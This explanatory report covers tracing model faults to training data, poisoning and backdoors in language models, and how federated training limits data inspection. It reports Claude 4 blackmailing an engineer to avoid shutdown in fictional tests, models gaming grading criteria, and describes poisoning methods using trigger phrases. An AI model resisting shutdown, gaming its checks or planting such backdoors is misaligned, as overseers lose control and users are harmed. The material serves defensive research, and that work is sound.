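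Checking such scores against the actual effects of removing data takes a lot of computation. *LoRIF* (2026) reports 2,550 training runs of a small GPT-2 model to measure the true effect of removing just 50 examples. The scores from one established method had a correlation of only about 0.36 with those effects. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) describes a validation with 270 retrained models, each with only 67 million parameters, and warns that influence scores can miss a group of similar sentences whose effect disappears only when all of them are removed. *STRIDE* (2026) extends testing to a model with 1.38 billion parameters trained on 18.2 billion tokens, only about 0.3% of the number in Olmo 3's training mix.

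Attribution methods can also disagree, which matters if money or blame depends on the answer. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports their claim. A company in a dispute over whether a publisher's books shaped its model would have a strong incentive to do so. Outsiders could challenge the choice only if they could run another method on the same data.

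### From a suspect example to a cause

A high score is only a lead. To confirm it, researchers change the data, retrain the model and see whether the behaviour changes.

*Probe-Based Data Attribution*, by Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri, examines a real fault in Olmo 2, an earlier model from the Allen Institute. The paper was published by Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. In one stage of fine-tuning, Olmo 2 learned from pairs of answers, one of which it was supposed to prefer. Afterwards, it complied with some harmful requests that it had previously refused, as long as they came with a formatting instruction such as a word limit. Xiao and Aranguri could show this change by comparing checkpoints from before and after the stage, without looking at the training data.

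Researchers needed the training data to find the cause of a model's harmful responses. They compared the model's internal activity during those responses with its activity on each of the 378,000 training pairs, and ranked the pairs by similarity. Many of the top-ranked pairs looked mislabelled: the "preferred" answer complied with a harmful request and the "rejected" one refused. Removing the top 30,000 pairs and retraining cut harmful responses by 63%, and swapping their labels instead cut them by 78%. Twenty language models had written the answers, and leaving out those from the four worst models cut harmful responses by 84%. Once the team had built its detector, the ranking cost about $30 in computing time, compared with about $320 for a gradient method and $500 for having another AI model judge every pair.

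Rosser and Lee, in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, had much less success with Olmo 3. They fine-tuned it on a sample of about 25,000 examples and tried to remove habits such as telling users "your feelings are valid". Fewer than 0.2% of the examples contained wording like that, yet the model kept the habit after the researchers removed the 10% of examples their methods ranked as most responsible. For most habits, targeted removal did no better than deleting examples at random. When they stripped all bold formatting from the training data, the model still used bold just as often.

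Refusing harmful requests was the exception. The same methods also worked when the researchers mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless ones. An AI judge found 97% of the bad examples, and removing the ones it flagged reduced misaligned answers from about 19% to zero. Rosser and Lee suspect that the model had already learned the stubborn habits at an earlier stage of training and that fine-tuning only brought them out. Training on coding problems alone also brought out most of them. If they are right, a developer that kept only its fine-tuning data would not have the data that produced these habits.

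Influence scores can also identify the right examples without explaining them. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), the scores picked out examples that made a model more or less misaligned, but the researchers still had no convincing account of what those examples had in common. In that case, the scores did not provide the explanation that *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) argues is the distinctive benefit of these methods.

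Sometimes the model that wrote the training answers matters more than the prompts. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied odd traits in a version of Google's Gemini, including confusion about the date and a tendency to blackmail people in a contrived test. For some small sets of prompts, removing the prompts from the training data did not remove these two traits, but having a different model write the answers did. In this case and Goodfire's, a record of which model wrote each answer would have been very valuable. Such a record is small and contains none of the text, so a developer could keep it even after deleting the answers. But Xiao and Aranguri used the answers themselves to work out which four models to suspect, and could not have done so with only this record.

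### How few documents a backdoor needs

Backdoors are a stronger reason to keep the data, because ordinary tests are unlikely to include the input that triggers them. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute trained 72 models from scratch and tried to make them produce gibberish when a prompt contained a trigger phrase. A hundred poisoned documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every model size. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

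The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens. If the other documents were about as long, the largest training set would have held roughly 155 million documents. An auditor who read 10,000 at random would have a 1.6% chance of seeing even one poisoned document, and would need to read about 430,000 for a 50% chance. A full scan by computer would do much better, since long runs of random tokens are easy to detect. Poison written in fluent prose would be harder to detect.

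Without the data, the auditor has to guess the trigger. A trigger of only three tokens, from a vocabulary of 100,000, already allows a million billion possibilities. The developer could also try to wash the backdoor out with more training on clean data. In the study this slowly weakened a different backdoor, which made the model switch from English to German, but the rate varied and the researchers tried only three versions. A developer that never found the trigger would not know whether the extra training had worked. (In federated training, an attacker can also poison the updates that clients send, which leaves no document to find.)

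### Data that look harmless

Even developers who have all the data may not recognise the problem. In subliminal learning, one model passes a trait to another through unrelated data. For example, researchers instruct a "teacher" model to prefer owls and have it write lists of numbers. A "student" model trained on those lists can then come to prefer owls as well, though a person reading the lists would find no reference to owls. The effect generally depends on the two models sharing starting parameters, but *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a review of recent papers, mentions a case of subliminal poisoning that transferred between different base models.

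Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that mixing ordinary data into poisoned fine-tuning data can strengthen the poison's effect. They told a teacher model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers in reply to prompts that mentioned the name Michael. A student trained on these lists alone never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists, written for prompts with other names or none, the student answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

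The effect also appeared with data other than number lists. When the team trained a model on 600 outdated bird names, again with Michael in the prompts, the model gave nineteenth-century-style answers 8% of the time. After the team added 20,000 current bird names under other users' names, the rate rose to 72% for Michael and stayed low for everyone else. A third experiment paired examples of a model gaming its grading criteria with an instruction that asked for such behaviour. A model trained only on these examples gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time under that instruction, not much above the untrained model's 4.3%. The rate was 15.7% when these examples made up a fifth of the training data and clean examples made up the rest.

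Clarke and colleagues suggest that the poisoned examples leave the model with an ambiguity. Every one of them contains both the task and the trigger, so the trait could belong to either. Clean examples of the same task show that the task is not responsible, which leaves the trigger. In their simplified model, the student acquires a share $S$ of the trait:

$$S=\frac{1}{1+\dfrac{c}{n_p}+\dfrac{c}{a+q\,n_c}}$$

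Here $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and $q$ measures how similar the clean task is to the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants $a$ and $c$ describe how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the trigger. With the paper's values of $a=50$ and $c=1{,}500$, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give a share of about 3%. Adding 100,000 clean examples of the same task raises it to 76%, while adding unrelated data ($q=0$) leaves it at 3%. The resemblance to the German experiment is not strong evidence, because the researchers chose the constants for illustration, and the formula doesn't explain why a very large number of poisoned examples can work without any clean ones.

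These experiments used small models and datasets built for the purpose, and none involved pretraining. Even so, they undermine a common shortcut in auditing, which is to test each batch of data separately and approve the batches that seem harmless. A batch that is harmless on its own can be harmful when combined with other data. An auditor would need to know what else was in the training mix and in what proportions, which is difficult if ten hospitals each check only their own records.

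Attempts to defeat a screen are also a problem. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) showed that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

### Testing the model instead

If harmless-looking data can produce a harmful model, it makes sense to examine the model. Behavioural tests require no training data, so outsiders can run them too. Anthropic (2026) tested models from six developers in the same simulations to see whether they would act against the people they worked for. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK AI Security Institute describes testing three Anthropic models in the role of a research assistant at an AI company, a job that would offer chances for sabotage.

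*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude 4 was the first model family Anthropic assessed for alignment during training. Anthropic found several serious problems, including extreme actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. It is hard to see how anyone could have predicted this behaviour from reading the training text.

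Much of this testing is now automatic. Anthropic's Petri tool, for example, uses AI agents to create test environments for other models. But Anthropic describes evaluations like Petri as "only proxies for real-world misalignment". A test covers the situations its designers, human or AI, thought to try.

Researchers can also look inside the model. OpenAI studied emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad example, such as insecure code, makes a model misbehave much more widely. It split GPT-4o's internal activity into "features" and found one that corresponded to a misaligned persona. The misbehaviour got worse when this feature was turned up and milder when it was turned down. A small amount of further training could reverse the misalignment, even with data unrelated to the original bad examples. The best argument that a developer can tolerate losing its training data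 is probably that it could still detect a fault like this, watch for it and largely repair it.

Examining the finished model alone would not show where a persona came from. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) tries to trace persona features back to pretraining text. The models' pretraining data were not public, so the researchers searched the open Olmo data. They could identify the kind of document that strongly activates the features, but could not tell whether the models had trained on those documents.

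| Question | With the finished model only | With the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model misbehave in a given situation? | Yes, by running the test | Hard to predict from the text |
| Can more training reduce the behaviour? | Often, and tests can measure the result | The original data may help but are not always necessary |
| Is there a backdoor? | Only if someone hits on the trigger or notices signs of it inside the model | A search may find it, but finding nothing is not proof |
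| Which examples taught the behaviour? | No | Sometimes, though confirming it takes retraining |
| Did the model train on a particular document? | Reciting it is good evidence; failing to recite it proves little | Yes, by searching for it |
| Does the next training set contain the same fault? | Not until someone has trained the next model | Yes, if the fault is visible in the text |

If each hospital tested the pneumonia company's model on new X-rays paired with laboratory results, the company would see that accuracy differed between hospitals, and it might correct the difference with further training. But it would not learn that three hospitals had been using a stricter definition of pneumonia, and those hospitals would go on labelling the next batch of X-rays the same way.

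## What do federated and on-device training hide?

The pneumonia company could ask its ten hospitals how they label X-rays, but a company that trains a keyboard model on people's phones has no practical way to question millions of data holders. In both cases, what the company can check depends on what the clients send back during training.

### One round of federated averaging

A group at Google gave federated learning its name in 2016. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, also introduced federated averaging, which is still widely used. One round has four steps:

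1. The server picks a random group of clients and sends them the current model.
2. Each client trains its copy on its own data, usually for several steps.
3. Each client sends back its new parameters, or just the change from the model it received.
4. The server averages the results, giving more weight to clients with more examples, and uses the average to start the next round.

If client $k$ has $n_k$ examples and returns the parameters $w^k_{t+1}$, and the selected clients have $n$ examples between them, the new model is

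$$w_{t+1}=\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,w^k_{t+1}$$

Suppose one parameter starts at 2.0. A client with 100 examples returns 2.4, and a client with 300 examples returns 1.6. The new value is $(100\times2.4+300\times1.6)/400=1.8$. The server cannot check the count of 300. The client might have only 30 examples that its software saved ten times each, and the server could not tell this from the returned value of 1.6.

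In the experiments, having clients take several training steps before sending an update cut the number of communication rounds by a factor of 10 to 100, compared with sending a gradient after every step. This made the method practical for phones with slow connections.

McMahan and colleagues present federated learning as a direct application of data minimisation, and say there is no reason to store updates once the server has applied them. Training no longer needs the updates at that point, but someone investigating a fault six months later would have good reason to want them.

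### Phones, institutions and personal copies

Training across phones and training across institutions use the same averaging step but are otherwise quite different. Kairouz, McMahan and colleagues (2019) call them "cross-device" and "cross-silo" training in their survey of the field, *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*. The table also includes personalisation, the form of on-device training in which the phone sends nothing back.

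| | Across phones | Across institutions | Personalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical number of clients | Up to 10 billion | 2 to 100 | One |
| Can the developer single out a client? | No | Yes | No |
| How often a client takes part | Probably once per training task | Possibly in every round | Whenever the phone adapts its copy |
| What the developer receives | Updates, or their sum | Updates, or their sum | Nothing |

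A typical federated training project on phones selects 50 to 5,000 devices per round and runs for 500 to 10,000 rounds over one to ten days. At least 5% of the selected phones drop out of a round, for example because someone unplugs them. If the model gets worse in round 400, developers probably can't reach the phones responsible again, and the owners may have deleted the messages used in training. When hospitals train a model together, each hospital normally returns for the next round, and developers can call its radiology department to ask about the data.

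Institutions can also divide the data by field instead of by person. A hospital might hold patients' diagnoses while a pharmacy holds their prescriptions. Nobody, including the hospital and the pharmacy, can then read a complete training example.

A personalised keyboard might learn its owner's surname, or a word the owner always misspells. The developer hears about a fault only if the user reports it, and usually can't reproduce it, because the developer's copy of the model never learned the mistake. A phone can also personalise a private copy of the model while contributing updates to the shared one.

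### How secure aggregation hides an update

Individual updates can reveal what a user typed. In keyboard models, each word in the vocabulary commonly has at least one parameter that changes only if the user typed that word, so anyone who sees which of these parameters changed can list the words. Suliman and Leith (2022), in *Two Models are Better than One*, recovered typed words and their order from the training of the next-word model in Gboard, Google's phone keyboard.

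Because updates can leak the words in the training data, engineers can also use them to inspect that data. If a bug had joined "Good" and "day" into one unknown word, an engineer might be able to see it in the updates. Any protection that hides the words from a snooper also hides them from the engineer.

Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data*, start from the fact that the server needs only the sum of the updates. In their method, each pair of clients agrees on a random number, called a mask. One client adds it to its update and the other subtracts it, so the masks cancel when the server adds everything up. Here are three clients with updates of 4, 7 and −2:

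| Client | Update | Masks | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | +5 (with B), −3 (with C) | 6 |
| B | 7 | −5 (with A), +8 (with C) | 10 |
| C | −2 | +3 (with A), −8 (with B) | −7 |
| Sum | 9 | 0 | 9 |

The server receives 6, 10 and −7, and correctly works out that the updates add up to 9.

The updates could instead have been 40, 7 and −38, which also add up to 9. With different masks, totalling −34 for A, +3 for B and +31 for C, they would even produce the same three messages, so nobody could tell the two cases apart by analysing what the server received. The clients differ a little in the first case, but in the second, A and C pull the model hard in opposite directions, perhaps because they label their data by opposite rules. An engineer who saw the separate updates would want to investigate that disagreement, but it can't be detected from the sum.

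Real systems use whole numbers that wrap around at a limit, like the hours on a clock, so that a masked value looks completely random. They must also handle phones that disconnect, because a missing phone's masks would no longer cancel. In Bonawitz and colleagues' design, each phone splits its secrets among the others, so that if enough phones remain, they can help the server remove the leftover masks.

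This would let the server remove a phone's masks and read its update if the phone's message merely arrived late. Each phone therefore adds a second kind of mask, and the other phones will help the server remove either kind from an update, but never both. The method tolerates the loss of up to a third of the phones. With 1,024 phones and about a million numbers in each update, it sends 1.73 times as much data as unprotected updates would.

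### Clipping and noise

A sum can still reveal something about one person. If only one user in a group typed an unusual surname, the sum would show that somebody had typed it, and the finished model might memorise it. Developers use differential privacy to limit how much any one person can affect what the system releases. In federated training, this usually means clipping and adding noise.

Clipping shrinks any update that is larger than a set limit. If $\Delta$ is a client's update, $\lVert\Delta\rVert$ is its overall size and $C$ is the limit, the client sends

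$$\Delta'=\Delta\cdot\min\left(1,\frac{C}{\lVert\Delta\rVert}\right)$$

The server then adds random noise whose standard deviation (its typical size) is a multiple of $C$. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy*, used a multiple of 7 in Gboard. For one British English model they settled on a $C$ of 5, so the noise had a standard deviation of about 35.

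With that limit, updates of 4, 7 and −2 become 4, 5 and −2, which add up to 7. Updates of 40, 7 and −38 become 5, 5 and −5, which add up to 5. So clipping has made the two sums different, but nobody could reliably tell 7 from 5 through noise of about 35. Gboard avoided drowning its model in noise by using at least 6,500 phones per round, which reduces the noise in the average to about 0.005. (Its algorithm links the noise from one round to the next, so these figures are only a rough guide.)

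Patterns shared by thousands of phones remain visible after this treatment. Suppose 2,000 phones take part in a round, and a tenth of each phone's clipped update relates to the same common word. Together they contribute up to $2{,}000\times0.5=1{,}000$, far more than the noise. Twenty phones with a rare dialect word would contribute 10, too little for an engineer to see in that round's sum.

The model might still learn the dialect word over hundreds of rounds, as contributions from new speakers add up. But it is unlikely to learn a word that only a handful of people use anywhere, because each phone took part in training the deployed Gboard models at most two to eight times.

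Clipping also shrinks gradients the most on the examples the model most needs to learn, because a model tends to produce large gradients on examples it handles badly. These examples often come from groups with little training data. *Mitigating Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Learning through Bounded Adaptive Clipping* (2025) reports that smaller groups often lose accuracy under differential privacy. It proposes setting a minimum clipping limit, and this improved accuracy on the worst-served classes.

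*Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (2019) describes an earlier experiment with images of handwritten digits. The researchers normally trained the model on 500 images of the digit 8 and 6,000 of each other digit. When they cut the number of 8s to 50, clipping and noise prevented the model from learning that digit at all unless they chose a weak privacy setting. An engineer who saw only noisy sums, and so could not count the 8s, might notice the poor accuracy on them but could not easily tell whether the cause was too few images, bad labels or the privacy protection itself.

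Limiting each phone's influence improves safety, because a single broken phone can't do much damage. But this relies on phones clipping their updates. Under secure aggregation, clipping happens on the phone and the server cannot see the result, so the developer needs extra checks to catch a phone that sends an unclipped update.

### What the developer can see

| What the developer sees | What it can find out | What it misses |
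|---|---|---|
| Raw data | Wrong labels, repeated examples, a suspicious phrase | Problems that are not visible in the examples |
| Individual updates | Which client is unusual, and sometimes which words it typed | Whether the unusual data are wrong or just rare |
| Sums of updates | How the group as a whole changes the model | Which clients disagree, and why |
| Noisy sums | Broad patterns shared by many clients | Most faults that affect only a few people |
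| Nothing (personalisation) | Whatever users report | Everything else |

Developers can also test a trained model by sending it to clients that took no part in training and collecting accuracy results on their data, as Kairouz and colleagues describe. For a keyboard, this could show that predictions are poor in Portugal, but not which sentences the model gets wrong.

"Developer" can mean a company's servers or its staff, which may be at different levels of the table. Of the more than twenty Gboard models that Xu and colleagues describe, only two used secure aggregation, and training with it was notably slower. For the rest, Google's servers briefly handled individual updates before adding noise. Staff worked with the noisy results because Google had set up its system that way, a policy it could change. Secure aggregation would have prevented Google from reading the individual updates even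 if it had changed that policy.

### Better accountability for whom?

The European Union's *TechDispatch on Federated Learning* (2025) is a briefing by technology staff at the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees privacy in EU institutions, and Spain's data-protection agency, the AEPD. It does not set out EDPS policy. The briefing explains that an organisation using data from several sources normally checks whether each source is complete, credible and up to date, then compares records between sources. Federated learning rules out that comparison, so the organisation cannot check the training data "as a whole".

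The same briefing also says that federated learning "improves accountability and auditability". The two claims are compatible because the benefit goes to controllers, the GDPR's term for organisations that decide why and how to use personal data. The briefing refers mainly to controllers that hold the data. A hospital that keeps its records can see who opens them and refuse a new use. If it had sent copies to the company, it would have to rely on the company's promises.

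The company does not get this benefit and is less able to show that the combined training data are sound, so both statements can be true of the same project.

The case for better accountability is weaker for phones. The owner holds the data, but according to the EDPS and AEPD briefing, people generally lack the expertise and resources to secure their devices for this kind of training. Few seem likely to audit a keyboard's training examples.

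The briefing suggests some partial substitutes for central checks. Private set intersection lets two organisations find the entries their datasets have in common without showing each other the rest. Two hospitals could use it to find patients they had both counted. The server can also test whether a client's update improves the shared model and treat improvement as a sign of good data, but this would disadvantage a hospital whose patients really are different. A third option is to measure how much the parameters change during training, but researchers disagree about whether a large change suggests good data when clients' datasets differ.

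*Data Pipeline Challenges of Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* (2024), written by the UK government's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit with the US standards agency, NIST, says that the organisation training the model cannot assess the quality of the data or even know whether they have the right format. It also says that there is often no observable difference between a malicious participant and an honest one with poor data.

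The two governments had run prize challenges for this kind of technology, using realistic but clean data. Every participant's data followed a format agreed in advance and came from the same overall distribution, and the organisers included no invalid or poisoned records. This was a reasonable way to compare privacy methods, but the results show only that the methods can work once somebody has checked the data, and federated learning makes that checking difficult.

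Sikha Pentyala, one of the winners, said that data scientists spend much of their time cleaning and preparing data, and that there is very little research on doing this across separate sites. Two other winners, Xiaowei Huang and Yi Dong, warned that inconsistent preparation at different sites could cause unexpected failures. The Responsible Technology Adoption Unit expected better checks to reach practical software within a few years.

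### Laboratories and hospitals

Institutions have some of the clearest legal reasons to use federated training. *From Pilots to Production* (Kotevska, Carlson and colleagues, 2026) describes datasets that cannot move because they are classified, export-controlled, proprietary, or covered by HIPAA, the GDPR or an institution's own policies. HIPAA and the GDPR do not generally ban moving data, so some of these barriers probably come as much from caution or local rules as from the statutes.

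Three US nuclear-security laboratories (Sandia, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore) now use federated training in production, exchanging only model weights. They first tried it by training language models of up to 70 billion parameters on recent scientific papers, divided evenly between the sites. Sandia publicised the project in December 2025. By September 2026 the laboratories had moved the system to classified machines and trained models on proprietary data from all three sites.

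In a separate demonstration, four US supercomputers trained a shared 7-billion-parameter model on different kinds of chemistry problems. The shared model did better than any site's own model, which is a reason to use the method besides legal compliance. The training data was public, so anyone could have checked the examples.

Kotevska and colleagues emphasize what happens before training more than most. They recommend quality checks and a common, versioned data format at every site, but warn that "the same schema does not guarantee the same meaning". The pneumonia labels would be an example, since every hospital fills in the same field. They also find that these projects usually fail because people and institutions coordinate poorly, and that in regulated fields approvals and agreements often determine how fast a project moves.

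Many hospital networks are at an earlier stage. ICT&health's *European hospitals test federated cardiology data platform* reported in September 2026 that seven European hospitals were testing the DataTools4Heart platform with real clinical data. ICT&health's *Canada builds national health data network for AI* reported the same month that Canada was backing 14 federated health-data projects with 55 partners. Canada's Digital Health & Discovery Platform is still developing its system. According to *A health data sharing platform putting federated learning into action*, the platform aims to let researchers analyse health data without moving sensitive patient information between institutions.

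Boutros (2026), in *Eleven quick tips for Biomedical Federated Learning*, lists cost, privacy and regulation as reasons large central datasets are often unavailable in medicine. Boutros also warns that federated training can make a model unexpectedly more accurate for some groups than others.

### The keyboard that changed its design

Gboard, Google's keyboard, is probably the best-documented consumer example of federated learning. It had more than a billion installs by 2018. *Applied Federated Learning* (2018) explained that a keyboard has access to much of what people type and that federated learning let Google train without collecting this sensitive text. *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (Zhang, Ramage and colleagues, 2023) likewise describes processing data on the device and combining it as early as possible to protect users.

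McMahan and colleagues also give a practical reason, which is that people write differently in messages than on web pages, so text from phones is better training data for a keyboard. They trace data minimisation to a 2012 White House report on consumer privacy, not to a statute. These reasons fit well with privacy law, but saying that Google adopted the design to comply with it would be an inference. Apple has also used federated learning for its QuickType keyboard and for Siri.

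*Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes Google's newer system, now in production for Gboard, in which phones upload their training data in encrypted form. Servers decrypt and process the data only inside trusted execution environments, protected hardware that runs agreed code on data the operator cannot read. Google was already using the same basic system in production by 2025 to summarise and count user data.

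Google still calls this federated learning. In 2024 its researchers proposed defining the term by clients' control over their data and how it may be used, rather than by where the data is. The new system would not meet the older definition, which requires raw data to stay with the client.

The new system reaches more people. When Google trained a Japanese model the old way, 35.5 million phones were available at some point over 38 days, but only 8.5 million contributed. Another 20.5 million never received any work, and 6.5 million received some but didn't finish it. Phones that were available more often, or at unpopular times, were more likely to take part, so the training data overrepresented their owners. The new system collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used them all equally. Most of the available phones it missed had no suitable data.

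Training an English model on the new system took three weeks instead of two months. The model met a privacy limit three times as strict, with no significant loss in typing speed or accuracy. The largest model so far has 10 million parameters, less than 1% the size of the smaller Olmo 3 model.

The main difference for inspection is that Google's servers now hold the raw examples temporarily. The decryption keys expire, after 30 days in one example from Daly and colleagues. Until then, an approved program could count unknown words or search for repeated text, provided it released only anonymised results.

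Each phone checks the list of approved programs before it uploads anything, and the hardware will run only those programs on that upload. If engineers later noticed that the keyboard had started suggesting the word "goblin", they could search the existing uploads only if an approved program already allowed that kind of search. Otherwise they would have to publish a new program and wait for phones to send new data.

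## Can poisoning be detected in federated training?

A developer that keeps its training text can search it for poison. In most federated systems the developer doesn't have the text, so it has to look for signs of poison in the clients' updates or in the combined model. This works fairly well when only a few clients send harmful updates and the server can compare them with everyone else's, but badly when most clients hold a little of the poison. Ordinary tests of the model can also miss a backdoor.

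### Attackers, mistakes and bad luck

A malicious client may poison its own examples and then train normally, or it may tamper with the update directly, which does more damage but requires control of the training software. A careless client may send a harmful update by mistake, for example after swapping two labels. An honest client can also do everything correctly and still train on data that someone else poisoned, such as conversations downloaded from a public website.

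*Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) notes that a detector cannot distinguish a system failure from a deliberate attempt to lower a model's accuracy. The developer still needs to know which has occurred, because it should phone a hospital that has swapped its labels by mistake but exclude one that is attacking the model.

Honest clients with unusual data can look like attackers too. In the pneumonia example, three of the ten hospitals follow a stricter labelling rule than the other seven. Suppose that for one parameter, the seven each send a change of 1.0 and the three each send −0.4. The ordinary average is 0.58. A common defence called the trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values of each parameter before averaging. If the server drops three from each end, it removes the values from all three strict hospitals and three of the others, and the average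 becomes 1.0. The strict hospitals probably have the better labels, but they no longer affect this parameter. The server can't tell from these values whether the three are honest hospitals or attackers, and if they were attackers, dropping them would be right.

Filters vary widely in how much they reduce accuracy. Shejwalkar and colleagues compared several on an image-recognition task with data divided unevenly among 1,000 clients. Plain averaging reached 86.6% accuracy. Krum, which keeps only the update closest to its neighbours, reached 46.9% because it discards what the other clients learned. Multi-Krum, which averages several such updates, reached 86.2%, and the trimmed mean matched plain averaging. These are overall figures, so they could hide a loss of accuracy for a small group of clients.

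### What the server has to see

Krum and the trimmed mean both require each client's individual update, so they can't be used with secure aggregation. Many real systems don't use secure aggregation, however. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists nine industrial platforms, only four of which support it. The other five could filter individual updates, but this would reduce users' privacy.

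To use clipping, the server only needs assurance that every update is within the size limit, and doesn't have to compare clients with one another. When clients clip their own updates under secure aggregation, a cryptographic proof could provide that assurance. Clipping also takes much less computation than Krum, which compares every pair of updates. For a round of 5,000 clients, Krum makes about 12.5 million comparisons, while clipping takes 5,000 checks.

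Testing the combined model requires neither individual updates nor a limit. After each round, the developer can run the model on examples it trusts and undo the round if accuracy falls. This catches broad damage but can easily miss a backdoor. *INDEXGUARD* (Dogani, İşler and Laoutaris, 2026) trained language models with ten clients, two of them malicious, and poisoned only 5% of the examples on those two. Within 30 rounds, the backdoor worked on nearly every input that contained the trigger. Accuracy on ordinary inputs stayed largely stable, so a standard test would not have detected the backdoor.

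A developer could also try to remove backdoors without finding them first. *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026) proposes planting a known backdoor, merging any unknown one with it, then breaking both with further training.

### How far can ten clients move the model?

Suppose 1,000 clients take part in a round with equal weight, and the server clips every update to a length of 1. Ten of the clients are malicious. Their combined contribution to the average is largest when all ten updates point in the same direction:

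$$\left\lVert\frac{1}{1000}\sum_{k=1}^{10}\Delta_k\right\rVert\le\frac{10\times1}{1000}=0.01$$

The ten can therefore shift the average by at most 0.01 compared with a round in which they sent updates of zero. (If they would otherwise have sent honest updates pointing the opposite way, the difference could reach 0.02.)

The limit depends on the server weighting all clients equally. Some servers may instead weight clients by the number of examples they report, which the server cannot check. If each honest client has 100 examples and each of the ten claims 10,000, the ten hold just over half the total weight and could shift the average by about 0.5, even with perfect clipping. A developer that relies on clipping should also cap the number of examples a client can claim.

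A shift of 0.01 can still matter, partly because honest updates cancel one another out. If the other 990 updates had length 1 and pointed in unrelated directions, their contribution to the average would have a length of only about 0.03. Honest updates usually point in more similar directions than that, especially early in training, so their contribution is usually larger.

Training also runs for many rounds. If 1% of all clients are malicious, each round's random sample of 1,000 will contain about ten of them, and their pushes could add up to 5 over 500 rounds. When attackers try to ruin the model's general accuracy, honest clients' updates counteract the attack, because the damage makes the model worse on their own data. Shejwalkar and colleagues ran one such attack for 5,000 rounds with 0.1% of clients compromised. Accuracy fell by less than five percentage points with clipping, and did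 not fall at all with Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean.

Honest clients' updates do much less to counteract a narrow backdoor, because few of these clients, if any, have examples that contain the trigger. The attackers' small changes to the model can therefore accumulate.

### Poison in honest clients' data

Attackers may not need to control any client. Organisations that fine-tune a language model together may each draw on public datasets or users' conversations, where someone can plant poisoned examples. Zhao, Hu and Liu (2026), in *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective*, tested this with ten clients that all followed the training procedure. They used two language models, each with 7 billion parameters, and trained for 100 rounds on question-answering data. The clients trained only an adapter, a small set of parameters added to the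 model.

When 10% of each client's examples were poisoned, the backdoor worked on 93% to nearly 100% of inputs that contained the trigger. When 2% were poisoned, it still worked on more than 70%. Accuracy on ordinary questions barely changed. A common word such as "Firstly" was about as effective a trigger as a rare string of letters, so a hospital or company that screens its data for odd-looking text could miss the poison.

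The researchers then varied the number of affected clients, keeping the poison at 10% of each one's data. The backdoor worked less than 1% of the time when one client in ten was affected, and more than 60% of the time when four were.

The results are more mixed than the abstract's description of existing defences as "fundamentally ineffective" against this threat. Krum and FreqFed, a filter that looks for unusual frequency patterns in updates, kept the backdoor's success rate close to zero as long as fewer than half the clients were affected. They lowered ordinary accuracy by 1 to 2 percentage points. With a third defence, FoundationFL, the success rate climbed even when fewer than half the clients were affected. All three failed once affected clients were in the majority. A filter of this kind looks for updates that differ from the rest, so if seven out of ten hospitals have the same poison,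 it sees the updates from the three clean hospitals as outliers.

Timing matters as well. Zhao and colleagues measured how much of each round's combined update pointed towards the backdoor. They took the difference between the average update of affected clients and that of clean clients as the backdoor direction. If $p$ is the part of the combined update $\Delta$ that lies along this direction, their ratio is

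$$\text{BSNR}=\frac{\lVert p\rVert^2}{\lVert\Delta-p\rVert^2}$$

If $p$ has a length of 0.6 and the remainder 0.8, the ratio of their squared lengths is $0.36/0.64$, or about 0.56. In the experiments, this ratio rose quickly, peaked and then declined. Once the model has learned the backdoor, it already gives the attacker's answer on poisoned examples, so those examples produce hardly any gradient and the affected clients' updates look normal again. A developer that starts checking updates late in training may find nothing, even though the backdoor works.

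The ratio cannot be used to detect poisoning, because calculating it requires knowing which clients have poisoned data. Its peak was also highest when about half the clients were affected. The paper attributes the decline above that share to having too few clean clients for a reliable comparison, not to a weaker backdoor.

Clients could look for the poison themselves, but each may have too few examples to recognise it. In *ProtegoFed*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave a screening method designed for central datasets to ten clients with poison in 10% of their data. Across four tests, the method found only 47% to 79% of the poisoned examples. It missed all of them on one client and flagged many clean examples on another. After screening, the backdoor still worked on 22% to 92% of triggered inputs.

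ProtegoFed detects poisoned examples by combining information from different clients. Before training, each client calculates a gradient for every example and groups the examples whose gradients have similar frequency patterns. Poisoned examples tend to form their own group because they train the model to give the same answer to many different inputs. Each client sends the server only the centre of its main group. The server compares these centres and can then help a client whose main group is poisoned. The method found 92% to 100% of the poisoned examples and reduced the backdoor's success rate to almost zero.

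This method is probably the best match for a consortium of hospitals that trust one another but not all of their data. It assumes that the server and every client are honest and willing to cooperate, so a malicious client could refuse to remove its poison. Zhao and colleagues therefore recommend combining it with a filter for malicious updates.

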